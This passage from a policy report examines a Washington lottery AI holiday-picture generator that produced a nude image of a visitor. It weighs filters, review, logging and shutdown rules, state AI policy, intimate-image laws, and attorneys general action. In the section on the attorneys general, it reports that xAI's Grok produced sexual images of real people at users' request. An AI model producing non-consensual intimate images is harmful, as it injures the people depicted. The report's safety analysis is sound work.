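The drawback is less variety. Visitors differ in build, age and skin colour, so each scene would need several bodies, and the results would still look more alike than freshly generated images. With 20 scenes and ten bodies for each, the lottery would have 200 pictures to approve, which is an ordinary job for an advertising department. For a promotion with a fixed board of holidays, this is probably the best single control. Limiting the scenes helps less but takes almost no effort. The lottery could have dropped the beach and water holidays and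 kept the cold-weather ones.

If the site does generate bodies, it needs an output filter. A filter that catches 95 per cent of nude pictures and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of clean ones would be somewhat better at catching nudity than the detector described earlier, which missed about 12 per cent. If a campaign generates 5,000 pictures and one is expected to be nude, this filter would lower the expected number of nude pictures reaching visitors from 1 to 0.05. About one campaign in 20 would then have an incident, compared with nearly two in three without the filter.

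The filter would also block about 50 harmless pictures, so almost everything it blocked would be a false alarm. These false alarms are a minor problem because the site can generate a replacement automatically, and the visitor waits only a few seconds longer. The generator still needs testing, even with a filter. If its true failure rate were 30 in 5,000, the same filter would let one or two nude pictures through.

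Human review before release would catch most of what a filter misses. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing 5,000 pictures would take about 14 hours, spread over a month. The wages would be trivial, but visitors would have to wait for their pictures. Emailing a picture the next morning to someone who played late in the evening would spoil much of the fun and require the lottery to collect email addresses. Reviewers may also stop looking carefully after approving thousands of harmless pictures. Review also raises a privacy problem, because a stranger at the agency or the vendor would see any nude picture before it was deleted, and the visitor might mind that almost as much as receiving it. A reasonable compromise is to have people review only the pictures the filter marks as doubtful.

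Logs would not stop a site from making such a picture, but the lottery could have used them to determine whether its site made this one, which it never settled in public. The site could record each picture's time, scene, seed, software version and filter score, and print a short reference number next to the logo. It could also keep a digital fingerprint of the picture, a string of characters computed from the file, so that staff could check a complaint without storing anybody's face. An exact fingerprint works only if the user still has the original file, because a screenshot or a censored copy produces a different one.

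A reporting route can be as simple as a button under the picture. The lottery sets the shutdown rule before launch, when reporters aren't calling. The rule might require staff to take the site offline after one plausible report of nudity, until the developers have explained the picture or shown that the site did not make it. A hoaxer could use this rule to close a promotion for a day or two, but reference numbers and logs could help staff dismiss most hoaxes quickly.

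### Live pictures or chosen ones?

Another way to avoid the problem is to generate pictures privately and publish only the good ones. The New York Lottery's "Picture a Win" campaign may have worked this way. According to Effie's *Picture a Win* (2024), an advertising awards entry, the campaign had New Yorkers imagine what they would do with a jackpot and used AI to turn their dreams into pictures for social media and digital billboards.

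Somebody presumably looked at each picture before it went on a billboard, though Effie's summary does not mention a review. On social media, the staff may have picked favourites or answered everyone who took part. If people could suggest any dream they liked, New York took a greater risk than Washington with the generator's input. But New York had more control over the output, because the staff could discard bad pictures.

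Neither Effie nor LBBOnline's *The New York Lottery spotlights how New Yorkers encounter the unbelievable*, which mentions the campaign in passing, describes players uploading their faces. A mistake would therefore more likely have embarrassed the lottery than a player. It would also have had a much larger audience, since everyone driving past can see a billboard.

"Picture a Win" won a bronze award, and according to Effie's summary, it led to more frequent play and some additional sales. This is weak evidence, because awards entries are written to make campaigns look good and the summary gives no figures. Still, it suggests that a lottery can promote the daydream of winning without generating a picture for each visitor on the spot.

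A picture of yourself on a yacht is more fun than a picture of a stranger's yacht, and lotteries have business reasons to offer personalized images. Khalid Jones, the director of the Virginia Lottery, explained these in Route Fifty's 2025 article *Virginia Lottery looks to AI to improve gamers' experience*. State lotteries once had close to a monopoly on legal gambling, but they now compete with casinos, sports betting and phone games for younger players, who expect a product to adapt to them. Jones imagined players using AI to design their own games. They would choose the colours, the stake and the range of odds, and upload a picture, such as his cat's face, to serve as the matching symbols.

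These were early conversations, and Virginia had not launched anything of the kind. Pictures of cats also avoid most of the trouble, since nudity is not a concern. But if players could upload any picture, many would choose their own face or a friend's. Virginia would then need much the same controls as Washington did, at least if its system redrew the pictures instead of just cropping them.

At a failure rate of one in 5,000, the risk to any one visitor is small. Nobody else sees the picture unless the visitor shares it, and the system makes no decisions about anyone's benefits, job or freedom. This is a mild use compared with what governments might do with AI, and it would be a pity if agencies gave up on anything playful because of one bad picture.

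But the benefit to the visitor is also small, so it is hard to justify skipping a filter or a day of testing, which cost little compared with a campaign of television commercials and billboards. Another concern, unrelated to nudity, is that a more vivid daydream sells more tickets, including to people who already buy too many. When Route Fifty asked Jones whether customised games might be more addictive, he said that with every improvement to a game his agency had to consider whether more players could get into trouble.

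### State rules, then and now

Washington Technology Solutions (WaTech), the state's technology agency, had issued interim guidelines on generative AI in 2023, before Test Drive a Win opened. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments* describes them as applicable to state agencies, so they covered the lottery. The guidelines were mild, and WaTech's *Governor's Executive Order on Generative AI* describes them as an initial framework meant to "encourage purposeful and responsible use."

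Governor Jay Inslee signed Executive Order 24-01 on 30 January 2024, about five weeks before the site opened. The order mostly directed WaTech and the governor's cabinet agencies to develop guidelines for buying, using and monitoring generative AI. Those guidelines did not yet exist when the site opened, so the lottery could not have followed them. The buying guidelines that WaTech later produced recommend, but do not require, a phase for monitoring a system after launch.

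WaTech's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025), which the state adopted on 11 December 2025, sets firmer rules. It does not formally replace the 2023 guidelines, and MRSC lists both. Under the policy, agencies that generate content with AI "must verify" that it is not potentially harmful or offensive. They must also manage the risks of their AI systems and put suitable controls in place.

It is unclear how an agency could verify pictures that go straight to visitors. A strict reading of the policy would require somebody to check each picture first, which would rule out live generators. The policy's general wording, which calls for "reasonable steps" to minimise harm, supports a more lenient reading under which a good output filter is enough. An agency would be wise to ask WaTech which reading applies before launch.

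The policy also prohibits using AI to make a picture of a real person without their "awareness or consent". A visitor who takes a selfie for a holiday picture knows that the site will make one, even if she never agreed to be topless in it, but a friend whose photo she uploads may not know. Test Drive a Win accepted uploads as well as camera shots, so an agency running such a site today would have good reason to allow only camera shots.

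The policy's heavier duties, a written adoption plan and at least yearly monitoring of outputs, would probably not apply to a lottery promotion. They cover only generative systems that pose a high risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. WaTech's *Washington's AI Strategy and Roadmap* likewise provides for faster adoption of lower-risk uses and more review of higher-risk ones. A lottery promotion would most likely be treated as lower-risk, and the lighter review could miss a rare, embarrassing failure.

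### Does the law reach an accident?

Washington has a criminal law and a civil law against fabricated intimate images, under provisions the legislature added in 2024. New Washington laws normally take effect about three months after the session ends, so these provisions were probably not yet in force on 30 March. It is more useful to ask whether they would cover the same accident today.

The Washington State Legislature's criminal statute, *Disclosing fabricated intimate images*, would cover the picture itself if the person shown is identifiable, because its definition includes computer-generated female nipples. But it punishes only someone who "knowingly discloses" such a picture, and the lottery's staff did not know this one existed until after the user had it.

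The civil law, the Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2024), looks more promising for a visitor at first. It allows claims against government agencies. A court can award the visitor's actual damages or statutory damages of up to $10,000, whichever is greater, as well as punitive damages. Ticking a box on a website would not count as consent to disclosure, because the law requires a signed agreement that describes the intimate image.

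However, the visitor would have to show that the disclosure was intentional, and that the agency knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. Neither law expressly excludes showing a picture to the person it depicts, but "disclosure" usually means letting somebody else see it. If a deployer kept its site running after a credible report and it happened again, the deployer would be in a weaker position because it could no longer say it was unaware of the problem, but intent would still be hard to prove.

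The federal law is a worse fit. The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a sexual "digital forgery" of a real person without consent, subject to further conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for lawmakers, notes that "knowingly" typically requires actual awareness of what the material shows. It adds that a court might not count sending a picture to one person as publishing, though at least one federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly in another context. The forgery must also be indistinguishable from an authentic picture, so a picture with fish floating above a bed might not qualify.

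The Act's other main provision gives websites 48 hours to remove an intimate picture after a valid request. This rule applies mainly to sites where users post content, which a lottery promotion is not. The site would also have nothing to remove if the only copy is on the visitor's phone.

An accidental picture shown only to its subject therefore probably falls outside all three laws. The visitor might still have an ordinary negligence claim, because both Washington laws leave other remedies open, but she would have to prove that the agency had been careless. The agency's test records and filter settings would then be important evidence.

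### What attorneys general now expect

These laws mostly deal with people who spread pictures, but state attorneys general have also put pressure on a company whose system makes them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), dated 23 January, announced that 35 attorneys general had written to xAI about its chatbot Grok. It cited an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day.

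Washington's attorney general, Nick Brown, was one of the 35 attorneys general behind the letter, which was a demand and not a lawsuit. According to his office, the group wanted xAI to explain how it would make Grok incapable of producing intimate images without consent, remove the existing ones, act against the users who had made them, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their content.

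Grok's users asked it to undress people, and the attorneys general wrote that this ability "appears to be a feature, not a bug", whereas in the lottery's case it was presumably a bug. Still, the first demand applies to what a system can produce, regardless of who asked for it. Testing cannot prove that a generator that draws bodies will never draw a naked one. Even after 15,000 test pictures without nudity, a rate of 1 nude picture in 5,000 remains plausible. A site that used only approved, clothed bodies could come much closer to meeting such a demand.

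Brown's office also pointed out that Washington's law on child sexual abuse material covers fabricated depictions. That should worry anyone who runs a site that accepts uploads, because a visitor could upload a photo of a child. A holiday picture generator may carry little risk on average, but the worst accident it could produce would be far more serious than the one in this case.

Oregon and Virginia went further and sued on 23 November 2026. The suits concern what the company allowed its users to make, according to Huo's *Virginia, Oregon sue Elon Musk's SpaceXSI over deepfake nonconsensual sexual images* (2026). OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the states argue Musk's companies disregarded safety while building and releasing Grok. If courts accept that argument, a company's testing before launch will matter much more than it did in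 2024.

Brown was one of the officials who signed the letter to xAI, but his office also represents every state agency in Washington. It would therefore have to defend the lottery if the lottery's image generator led to a similar claim.
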